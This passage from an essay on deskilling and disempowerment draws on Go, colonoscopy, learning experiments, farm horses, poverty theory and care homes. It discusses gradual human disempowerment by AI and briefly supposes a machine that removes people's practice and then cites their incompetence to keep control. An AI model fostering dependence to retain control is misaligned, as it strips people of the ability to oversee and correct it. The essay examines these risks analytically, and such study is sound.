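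Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and subtracted its number from 60, so a game with a new sequence at move 10 scored 50. This novelty score tends to fall over the years, because a growing record of games makes it harder to be original early, but it jumped after 2016. The new moves also improved. Before the superhuman programs, a novel move was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

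Memorising the machine's moves may account for some of the players' improvement, but they seem to have understood something as well. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues left those out, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 practically every game has reached a sequence with no precedent, so players could not have memorised the right reply. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

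No group of professionals carried on without the programs, so the study cannot show that either the programs or novelty caused the improvement. Something else that changed around 2016 might have helped, but an unrelated cause would be quite a coincidence after 66 flat years, and other research groups have found the same rise. Whatever the cause, professionals did not get worse in the five years after machines overtook them. The scores measure what they can do alone, because they compete without a computer's help.

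The scores cover only people who went on playing. After his defeat, Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more. But he retired in 2019, while he could still play superbly, explaining that even if he became the best human player, there would be an opponent nobody could defeat.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection programs analyse the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The program came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the study could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with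 those from the three months after.

Before the program arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when it was off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the program.

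Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

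The workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI program was introduced and 1,382 in a period of about the same length afterwards, even though the second figure leaves out the first hundred at each centre. The busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long they spent looking.

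The examinations that did use the program make this explanation more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% earlier, when they worked unaided. Similar programs had raised detection by about 8 points in earlier randomised trials, so if the doctors' skill and everything else had stayed the same, the aided rate should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined more than the program could make up for, but hurried work or healthier patients would lower both the aided and the unaided rates without any loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

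Not every colonoscopy study suggests deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later study, calls that study's result reassuring. It is therefore best to treat the Polish drop in detection as real but its cause as uncertain.

If the doctors did lose something, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. They performed 648 unaided examinations in the later period, about four-fifths as many as before, and three months is a short time to forget a skill used for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the program become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. In that case, their effort would have declined more than their ability.

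Patients may still be better off overall. Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which a detection program helped doctors at every skill level while they were using it. A hospital that never turned its program off might have little reason to care about doctors' unaided skill until the program failed or someone needed to check it.

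### After the help stops

Randomised experiments avoid the workload problem in the Polish study, because chance decides who gets the help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and the group had to solve three more problems alone. The other group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay.

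| Task | People in the analysis | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before the help began, and the gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. The three gaps in solving were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which are small to moderate. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

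In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in solving. If those who skipped could have solved the problems, about half of the harm came from not trying. The rest may reflect missed practice, since people without AI had worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People don't normally forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so those who used AI probably did not lose ability in the way a parent with dementia does.

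How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

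In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.74) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

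Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the developers at work and sorted those with AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
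| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and, again, people chose their own approach. But two developers who had AI write the code and asked questions about it evidently still understood it. These assistants also answered only when someone typed a question. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which do the work on their own.

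A longer experiment, in chess, randomly assigned who could ask for answers. *Research platform overview*, by Poulidis, describes twelve weeks of training for more than 200 members of chess clubs. Everyone received the same automatic tips, but one group could also ask the program to reveal a solution at any time. According to Knowledge at Wharton, that group improved by 30% and the other by 64%. Neither group's skill declined, but the option of asking for answers more than halved what people gained, in a game where machines have been ahead since the 1990s and players still have good reason to improve. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the students knew they were relying on the help too much but used it more and more.

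*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its randomised experiment, people who had used AI did no worse afterwards without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they tested whether people had taken in the solution, not whether they could solve another problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this difference is weak evidence either way.

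### Why the Go players improved

Go professionals had to keep practising, because nobody could play their matches for them. The chess students could have the program work out a move whenever they got stuck, and the developers could hand over whole tasks. The Polish doctors were more like the Go players in this respect, since their program was off for nearly half of their examinations.

The doctors got much poorer feedback than the Go players. After a Go player makes a move, a program can show him how much it reduced his chances of winning and what he should have played. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she can't learn from the mistake. On a day with AI, she learns at once where the adenoma is, but perhaps before she has looked properly herself. The order seems important because people can learn by comparing a machine's answer with their own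 attempt, but may have nothing left to attempt if the answer comes first.

People also need a reason to do the task themselves. A Go professional who let a program choose his moves would be cheating, and the win would be worthless to him. The people solving fractions got the same pay whatever they did, so skipping was sensible for anyone who was bored. The developers were told to finish as fast as possible, which is a reason to delegate. Doctors have a far better reason to look carefully, because a missed adenoma may become a cancer, but they may feel that reason less if they come to think of detection as the program's job.

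These differences fit the results fairly well, but no experiment has varied all three in the same task. Go is also unusual because people value it partly for being played by humans. They don't value colonoscopies for being performed by humans, and most of the work that keeps a society running is more like colonoscopy in this respect. If a machine did the whole examination better, doctors would have little reason to do it themselves, and they would probably lose the practice and feedback.

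### Losing the skill, or losing interest

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the danger enfeeblement. As machines take over more work, people gradually lose the knowledge and skill needed to run their own civilisation, until they are "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks preventing this will take a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability, because technical fixes will not be enough.

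B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, accepts the danger but thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Passengers on the ship would lose their seamanship, but Rousse worries more that they would stop caring where it went. By care he does not mean affection. He means being involved in the world so that some things matter more than others, and he points out that members of a drug cartel have this too. He divides it into four skills, all of which need practice:

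- **Receptivity** is being open to things that turn out to matter, as when someone falls in love with a person no dating app would have picked.
- **Articulation** is turning a vague unease into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women to recognise and organise against something many of them had experienced.
- **Commitment under uncertainty** is staking oneself on a project or a person without a guarantee.
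- **Coordination** is making requests and promises and holding one another to them.

In Rousse's view, people form their values by noticing things, arguing about them, and making commitments that they keep or revise. They don't have ready-made values that a machine could simply read. A machine that drafts every letter, arranges every meeting and picks the best option removes the occasions for forming values. It could satisfy every request while leaving people with fewer and fewer things they want to ask for.

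The evidence supports part of Russell's account. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less about the code they were responsible for, and they learned least about finding errors, the skill people would most need to check a machine's work. But Russell is writing about a civilisation over generations, and these experiments lasted between 15 minutes and 12 weeks. The Go players also show that being surpassed does not enfeeble people unless they also stop doing the work or stop paying attention to it.

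Rousse offers no data, and it is hard to say what would test his claim. The extra skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence of a loss of care, because someone who declines to finish a dull fraction problem for no extra pay may still care about her children or her town. Shen and Tamkin's developers reported enjoying the work whether or not they had AI. The chess students are a more interesting case, because they had joined a club to get better and knew that the answers were holding them back, but kept asking for them. They seem to have cared as much as ever but acted on it less. Rousse would probably see this as an early stage of the problem, since he thinks care has to be exercised to last.

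Lee's retirement fits Rousse better than Russell, because Lee stopped while his skill was intact. Working horses also lost their place with their strength intact, but only because their labour was no longer worth paying for. Lee's colleagues are evidence against Rousse, because they went on competing and tried more new ideas than before, although they could have got the best move from a machine every time. So a better machine doesn't determine whether people keep caring about an activity. Rousse might reply that the rules of Go protect what he values by making players take their own risks, and that few other activities have such rules.

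People can also hand over a task so that they can care about something else. The emigrant mother who lets her daughter deal with the bank may have more time for her garden and her friends. Rousse's argument would succeed only if machines took over the noticing, promising and deciding in most parts of life at once, and not just the accounts.

### Disuse compared with dementia

Dementia often takes the ability to compare options before the capacity to care about them, the opposite order from enfeeblement in Rousse's sense. Medhi, the invented blood donor with dementia, cannot compare two kinds of donation, but he still values giving blood. An enfeebled person could compare them easily but would not much mind whether she gave blood. If the power to consent depends on valuing things, as Bromwich and Millum argue, a complete loss of care would be in one respect worse than Medhi's condition. The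 experiments show nothing close to a complete loss, and someone who has stopped caring about many things may still have the capacity to care.

Loss of skill through disuse differs from dementia in its cause, and therefore in what people can do about it. Dementia comes from brain disease, which practice cannot cure. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully has a healthy brain and could presumably start again, though recovery isn't certain. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so they cannot say whether the harm would last an hour or a year. They do cite a trial in which undergraduates' losses from AI-assisted coursework lasted, and they warn that effects that build up over years may be difficult to reverse. Someone who has used an assistant since childhood may have no earlier skill to recover.

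Whoever arranges the work can also prevent disuse. The chess students' results depended on whether the program had a button for revealing the solution, which its builders decided. Care staff can also cause disuse if they reward residents for being dependent. A daughter cannot prevent her mother's dementia, so she is seldom to blame for it. A machine or a company that removed every chance to practice, and then cited people's incompetence as a reason to keep control, would be more like the Osage guardians, who stood to gain from their wards' failure.

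Through disuse, a population can also lose a skill that none of its members has lost, which has no parallel in one person's illness. Suppose 1,000 doctors can read a scan unaided, 40 of them retire each year, and their replacements learn to do it only with a machine. After 25 years no practising doctor can read a scan unaided, although no individual doctor's ability has declined. Humanity could go into absolute decline in this way with everyone in perfect health, and tests that compared each person with her younger self would not detect it.

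### Practice and teaching

A mother recovering from a stroke is a better model here than a mother with dementia. She may take twenty minutes to button a shirt that her son could button in one. If he always does it for her, she may never regain the use of her hand, so a good carer lets her struggle for a while and helps when she is stuck. There is much less reason to do this for a mother with advanced dementia. Her carer may encourage her to dress herself for as long as she can, because it slows the decline or preserves her dignity, but teaching her to manage her pension again would only distress her. The duty to provide practice and teaching depends on a realistic chance that they will work.

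People whom machines have overtaken would usually have that chance, so machines that cared for them would owe them things that a child does not owe a parent in irreversible decline. They would owe people explanations as well as answers, hints if they wanted to find the answer themselves, and some real work to do unaided, followed by an honest account of how it went. Similarly, the emigrant's daughter can choose to help her mother learn the language as well as interpret for her, instead of only interpreting for thirty years.

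Practising without the machine can harm other people. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the program and 22.4% without it, so turning it off for 1,000 patients to keep the doctors sharp would leave about 29 more people with undetected adenomas. Doctors could instead practise on recordings of past examinations in which the adenomas are already known. That would harm nobody, and the doctors would learn what they had missed, which they don't on an ordinary day without the program.

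A duty to offer people practice does not include a right to force it on them. Liu and colleagues think AI systems should learn from good mentors, who know when not to help. Rousse reports that Brian Christian, one of Liu's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of her flourishing. But a machine that refused to do an adult's sums to keep her good at arithmetic would be paternalistic. On the threshold view, a competent person may let a skill go, even unwisely. The chess students suggest a way to avoid this paternalism. They knew that they asked for too many answers, so at the start of each week they could have chosen a program that refused to give them. The program would then have been carrying out their own decision.

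The case is different when others depend on the skill. A hospital may require its doctors to practise it, whether they like it or not, to protect patients. By the same reasoning, a society that relied on machines could require some people to stay able to check the machines, and pay them for it, without claiming to know what was good for anyone.

Even if doctors kept up their skills, those skills would last only until they retired. Machines that took over the hospitals would therefore have to keep the medical schools open, and give students their own patients, for people ever to be able to take the hospitals back. A daughter who takes over her mother's bank account doesn't have to train anyone to replace her mother.

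## Working horses, and people whose labour loses its price

Doctors who keep up their skills can still lose their living if a machine does the work for less. A skill earns money only while somebody needs the work and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere, and that can change while the worker's ability stays the same, as happened with horses on American farms.

### Twenty-six million horses

A horse could pull a plough as well in 1950 as in 1910. In 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, an average of three or four per farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The later figures in the table come from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture.

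| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1910 | over 24 million |
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | under 3.4 million |

By the 1954 Census of Agriculture, which Southeast AgNet (2026) cites, tractors outnumbered horses and mules by about 4.69 million to 4.1 million.

Horses also became cheaper as they became scarcer. The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013) gives the average value of a farm horse as $105.85 in 1910–14 and $84.40 at the start of 1939, although the number of horses had halved since 1915. Scarcity normally raises prices, so farmers' demand for horses must have fallen faster than the supply.

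A farmer keeps a working horse only if its work is worth more to him than its feed and care. He has no reason to pay more for that work than a tractor would cost to do it, so the tractor's cost limits what the horse's work is worth to him. Suppose the horse costs $90 a year to keep. If a tractor would cost $150 for the same work, the horse is cheaper. When better tractors bring that cost down to $60, the farmer loses $30 a year by keeping the horse, though it is as strong as ever. The actual savings were of this order. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut operating expenses per acre by up to half, compared with mules, for some kinds of work. Horses and mules were expensive to feed, and White estimates that they ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow.

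For a long time engines replaced few farm horses. Steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds and tended to sink into the mud. The early petrol tractors ploughed well but were too heavy and low to work among growing maize or cotton, so a farmer who bought one might still need horses for the rest of the season. In 1925 International Harvester released the Farmall, a light tractor with high clearance that could do both jobs. Other manufacturers copied it, and tractors began to replace horses on a large scale. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

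Some of the decline in numbers harmed no horse, because farmers bred fewer. But slaughterhouses took many horses that no longer had work. In 1940 federally inspected plants turned 6% of the horses and mules leaving farms into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. By 1956 the share was 49%. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 2.7 million animals between 1948 and 1958. These horses had not declined in the absolute sense, but they still suffered an absolute loss, because they lost the means of staying alive.

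### Leontief's comparison

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief used horses to warn people about their own work. He began with a puzzle about productivity, which economists usually measure as output divided by the number of workers. If a farm harvests 1,000 tons with ten horses, and later the same amount with two horses and a tractor, output per horse has risen from 100 tons to 500. By this measure, horses were most productive when farmers were getting rid of them. Leontief made the same point about telephone operators, whose productivity would become infinite when the company dismissed the last one. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers still need the workers.

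Four years later, Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had in farming. But tractors displaced farmhands as well as horses, and the farmhands did fairly well. Millions moved to factories and services, and White estimates that without the tractor the United States would have been almost ten per cent poorer in 1955. People could find other work because engines had replaced only their muscles. In a 1982 passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), Leontief argued that computers were now taking over the functions of the nervous system too, in services as well as in manufacturing, so past experience might not be a reliable guide.

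Workers have not yet been replaced the way horses were. Labour still receives about 60% of American national income, roughly the share it has received for a century. This is only partly reassuring, because the number of horses also stayed high for decades after engines arrived.

Leontief also did not think that people could save their jobs by accepting lower pay. He wrote that in many operations even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with powerful machines, and that a general wage cut would only delay their adoption for a while. A person also has a *k*, the cost of food and housing, and if the price of her labour falls below it, she cannot live on what she earns, however willing she is to work.

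But, as Leontief put it, "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. They could vote to share out the remaining work and support everyone's income through taxes and social insurance. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose. Leontief wanted to resume this process by shortening the working day, week, year "or even labor life". Moravec later proposed the last of these, with a retirement age that falls to zero.

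People can also own property. When a tractor replaced a horse, the savings went to the farmer who owned the horse. A person with land, a house or shares in the tractor company can gain from the machine that takes her job. Someone who has only her labour to sell is closer to the horse's position, and has to rely on the vote or on other people's goodwill. Goodwill now supports many horses, since few owners need them for ploughing. American farms had 3.7 million horses and other equines in 2002, 19.3% more than in 1997, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*.

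### When a shirt costs more

People whose income holds steady can still become worse off in absolute terms when those around them grow richer. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen explained this by distinguishing goods from capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be. He saw poverty as an absolute lack of certain capabilities, but the goods a person needs for those capabilities often depend on what everyone else has.

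Sen took his best-known example from Adam Smith. The ancient Greeks and Romans had no linen shirts and did not miss them, but in most of eighteenth-century Europe a labourer without one would have been ashamed to appear in public. Suppose a labourer earns 100, spends 85 on food and rent, and can go out respectably in a shirt that costs 10. His neighbours prosper and start wearing linen shirts that cost 25. He now needs 110 to go out without shame, so even a rise to 105 would not be enough. His relative poverty in shirts has left him absolutely unable to do something he could do before. Peacock follows this reasoning to what he calls the "affluent poor", people with plenty of goods who still count as poor by Sen's standard.

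The sociologist Peter Townsend thought that poverty was entirely relative. He defined people as poor if their resources fell seriously short of those of the average person or family in their community. Sen objected that, on this definition, gains shared by everyone would hardly reduce poverty, and a general collapse might leave many people in misery without registering as a sharp increase in poverty. In *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*, Townsend (1985) replied that society, and especially the state, is always "manufacturing" new needs while it decides who gets the resources to meet them. He thought Sen underestimated these needs because of an individualism rooted in neoclassical economics.

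Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, thinks the reply implies that needs grow as fast as national output, and doubts that they do. Dunn finds that, in surveys from many countries, what people count as a necessity depends on how those around them live but does not rise in proportion to average income. Seebohm Rowntree, who surveyed poverty in the English city of York three times, raised his poverty line faster than prices but more slowly than wages.

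The disagreement matters a lot to anyone whose income grows more slowly than the economy. When average income is multiplied by *g*, let the cost of meeting a person's needs be multiplied by *g* to the power *e*. Needs that never change have an *e* of 0, Townsend's definition implies an *e* of 1, and Rowntree's practice falls in between. Suppose average income grows tenfold, while the income of a woman who could just meet her needs doubles. She then has twice what she needs if *e* is 0, but only a fifth of it if *e* is 1. If *e* is 0.5, her needs cost about 3.2 times as much as before, and her income covers 63% of that. She can no longer meet her needs if *e* is above about 0.3.

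This threat may be milder for a humanity that machines have overtaken than for a poor man in a rich town. Customs about shirts come from other people, and nobody is ashamed of having less than a machine. If machines or a few firms take most of the new output, the woman's neighbours are no richer than she is. Her needs could still rise if courts and tax offices became too complicated to deal with, as they might in a society of cognitively enhanced people, and she had to pay for an expensive machine adviser.

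### Rich people with little influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider how humanity as a whole might lose its influence without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and they get most of their money by working. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

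In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even add to it, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose total spending is 100 and people account for 70 of it. If total spending grows to 1,000 and people's spending doubles to 140, they can buy twice as much, but their share drops from 70% to 14%, and most of what the economy builds and researches is for somebody or something else. Kulveit and colleagues would regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends of their own. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who make more elaborate traditional art and spread it more widely than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

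The loss may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate a great deal without being permanently disempowered, as long as they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A tribe that lets a federal agency keep running its clinic has all three.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think the milder outcome could turn into this one in several ways, the most concrete being competition for land, energy and raw materials. Land stays limited even if AI makes many goods cheaper, and if machines earn more from a field or a power station than people do, the machines' owners can outbid other people for it.

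Suppose every household's income doubles while the price of a scarce necessity, such as heated housing, triples. The effect on each household depends on how much of its income it was already spending on the necessity.

| Spent on the necessity before | Same amount costs now | Left for everything else before | Left for everything else now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 70 | 110 |
| 60 | 180 | 40 | 20 |
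| 80 | 240 | 20 | nothing, and 40 short |

The first household is better off. The second keeps its home but has half as much money for other things, which may not matter if AI has made those things ten times cheaper. The third cannot keep its home, and cheaper entertainment will not make up for that. If income is multiplied by *m* and the price of a necessity by *q*, a household that spent a fraction *a* of its income on the necessity can no longer afford the same amount when *aq* is greater than *m*. Here that means any household that spent more than two-thirds of its income on housing.

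Even the first household is safe only if the price stops rising. If its income grew by 5% a year and the price by 8%, housing would take up its whole income after about 43 years, even though its income rose every year. In practice the household would move somewhere smaller, and high prices would encourage firms to build power stations and flats, though land near where people want to live is harder to add.

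Kulveit and colleagues also warn that firms may stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because machines are better customers. People's small share of the market doesn't seem enough to cause this. A bakery with a thousand paying customers stays open even if the data centre next door spends a million times as much as they do. It closes if the customers run out of money, or if the data centre drives up its rent and electricity bill. So the danger depends largely on whether people lose income or have to compete with machines for resources.

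People might also lose the ability to notice and correct what was happening. Markets could move too fast for them to follow, and laws that machines draft for other machines could become unreadable to humans. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

The state is supposed to prevent all this, but that protection might weaken too. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI profits and used automated police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their people. Companies that gained from automation could also spend their profits on lobbying for more of it.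 Fewer people would train for jobs they expected machines to take.

People may get a late warning that their labour is losing its value. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before machines can do the last of those tasks. Farm horses were in a similar position before the Farmall tractor, when farmers still needed them for cultivating.

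Each of these steps is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly note that evidence for one step in a pathway like this is not evidence for the whole pathway. There is historical evidence that workers can be priced out and that oil states can neglect their citizens, but no one has seen machines outbid a whole population for food.

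### Ownership, trade and taxes

An economist can accept that people's share of influence might shrink and still doubt that they would become poor. Trade theory gives one reason. If people kept all their land, tools and knowledge, they could ignore the machines and go on producing for one another as they do now. They would trade with the machines' owners only when it made them better off, so better machines could not by themselves make people as a group poorer.

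This is a good argument, and it shows why it mattered that the horses owned no land. A herd that owned its pasture could have lived on it after the tractors came. But many people do not own the land they depend on either. If a landlord can let a field to an AI company for three times the rent, the landlord gains and people as a group are richer, but the tenant cannot carry on as before and may go hungry.

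Income from capital is the natural answer to falling wages. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. It then grows to 1,000 and wages disappear, so all 1,000 goes to owners. People would need to own only a tenth of the capital to receive 100, the economy's entire former output. Landowners would also gain from the same rise in prices that threatened their tenants. But people own capital unequally. Those who, like the horses, have only their labour would benefit least, and a family that lived on wages and had no savings would go from a modest income to none.

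Redistribution could help them, and growth would shrink the share of the economy it required. If meeting everyone's basic needs costs 30, that is 30% of an economy of 100 but only 3% of an economy of 1,000. Even if necessities tripled in price, the share would be 9%. A society that rich could easily afford to support everybody, so if anyone went hungry, the cause would be political failure rather than scarcity.

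Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only shifts the burden onto the state. People who lived on government payments would no longer finance the government through taxes on their work, and the state would gain economic leverage over them. This argument has some force, but it is not conclusive. Pensioners in today's democracies do little paid work and many live largely on the state, yet politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Hanson argues that the institutions retirees share with the young also protect them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. So a state can keep paying people it does not need, at least where they already had political power.

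The remaining doubt is about states that need almost no human workers, soldiers or officials. Pensioners vote in countries that still depend on such people, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody knows how long the right to vote would last if none of them had any leverage. Property rights are vulnerable in the same way. The Osage owned some of the most valuable oil rights in the world, but county courts put their income under the control of guardians. Capital income and redistribution could keep people well off in a world of better machines, but only while someone with power enforces their claims.

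### Who protects a frail parent

Suppose a son lives in his elderly mother's house, controls her money and gives her too little to eat. A neighbour or doctor may notice how thin she is. A social worker can visit, and a court can end his control of her money or send him to prison. None of these people needs the mother's labour. They act partly out of sympathy, partly because the law requires it, and partly because they will be old themselves one day. Although the mother is weaker than her son, the people on her side are not, and they can make him behave because he needs a job, a reputation and his freedom, all of which depend on other people.

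Frail parents are protected by other people, such as doctors, judges and voters. If machines had taken away everyone's leverage at once, those protectors would have lost theirs too. A humanity that could do everything it can do today might then be less secure than a woman of ninety who cannot get out of bed. Other machines could perhaps protect people, as Moravec expected law-abiding firms to help suppress those that broke the law, but people would have to rely on those machines' willingness to do it.

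The help people would need also differs from nursing. The redundant horse needed hay, not someone to teach it to pull or decide where it should walk. Likewise, a healthy woman whose work no longer sells needs an income or some land, but she no more needs a guardian than the emigrant mother does. Adult children who support a parent because she cannot earn a living have the same reason to do so whether her hands are arthritic or her factory has closed, so this duty does not depend on a loss of ability.

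A mother who gives her house to her son can reserve a legal right to live there for the rest of her life, but she has to do so before she signs it over. People likewise have more bargaining power while employers and governments still need them. They could use that time to spread the ownership of land and capital more widely and to entrench rights that do not depend on being useful. The mother's right would still do little to protect her without a court that her son had to obey, and people would need the machines to have some lasting reason to obey human courts.

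## Care-home residents and the choice to depend

A mother who gives her house to her son but reserves the right to live there has chosen to depend on him, on terms she set. People might also choose to depend on machines. If they did, an elderly parent's frailty would be a poor comparison, because hardly anyone chooses to be frail. But it can be hard to tell whether someone has really chosen to depend on others. Some care-home residents moved in because they wanted company and regular meals, and others because a fall left them no alternative. After the move, staff influence how much help residents ask for.

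### Deciding and carrying out

The ethicist Bart Collopy, writing on long-term care, distinguished decisional autonomy (deciding what to do) from executional autonomy (being able to do it oneself). A woman whose hands are too stiff for buttons has lost executional autonomy over getting dressed, but she keeps her decisional autonomy if she asks for the blue cardigan and the carer brings it.

Health Care Ethics USA describes frail patients who can make decisions but cannot act on them as one of the greatest challenges for their carers. One reason may be that a resident who needs physical help depends on someone else's willingness to give it. If she wants to sit in the garden and nobody comes to push her wheelchair, she stays indoors, even though nobody has found her incompetent or overruled her. The law on mental capacity restrains a carer who claims the right to decide for her, but it does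 much less about a carer who keeps putting off her request.

Someone can also hand over nearly every task and remain in charge. A company director with a driver, a cook and an accountant may do very little for herself, but she still controls her life because her staff follow her instructions and she can dismiss them. An Osage adult under a guardian in the 1920s might have driven and cooked for herself but been unable to spend her own money. So how much others do for a person doesn't show whether she is in charge.

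The director can delegate decisions as well as tasks, by telling her accountant to pick a pension and not bother her with the details. She still decides who picks it, what the accountant may do without asking, and when the arrangement ends. If she hands over those decisions too, it is hard to see how she is still delegating.

### Attention for those who need help

Some of the dependence in care homes comes from the homes themselves. *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) describes a ward where six staff looked after 48 residents. Observers spent an hour on each of eleven mornings recording what residents did for themselves during morning care and how the staff reacted. Residents acted independently more often than not, but the staff usually didn't respond when they did. When a resident acted dependently, the staff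 almost always supported the dependence.

Margret Baltes and other colleagues found the same pattern in *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* (1983), which followed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. It was similar for men and women, for new and long-standing residents, and for residents in better and worse health. If the staff had simply been responding to need, health might have made more of a difference.

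People tend to repeat behaviour that brings them something they want. In a care home, where attention may be scarce, a woman who waits for help with her blouse gets ten minutes of company that she would miss if she buttoned it herself, so waiting is sensible. Staff can encourage this without intending to, because with eight residents each, they can get everyone to breakfast sooner by doing up the buttons themselves.

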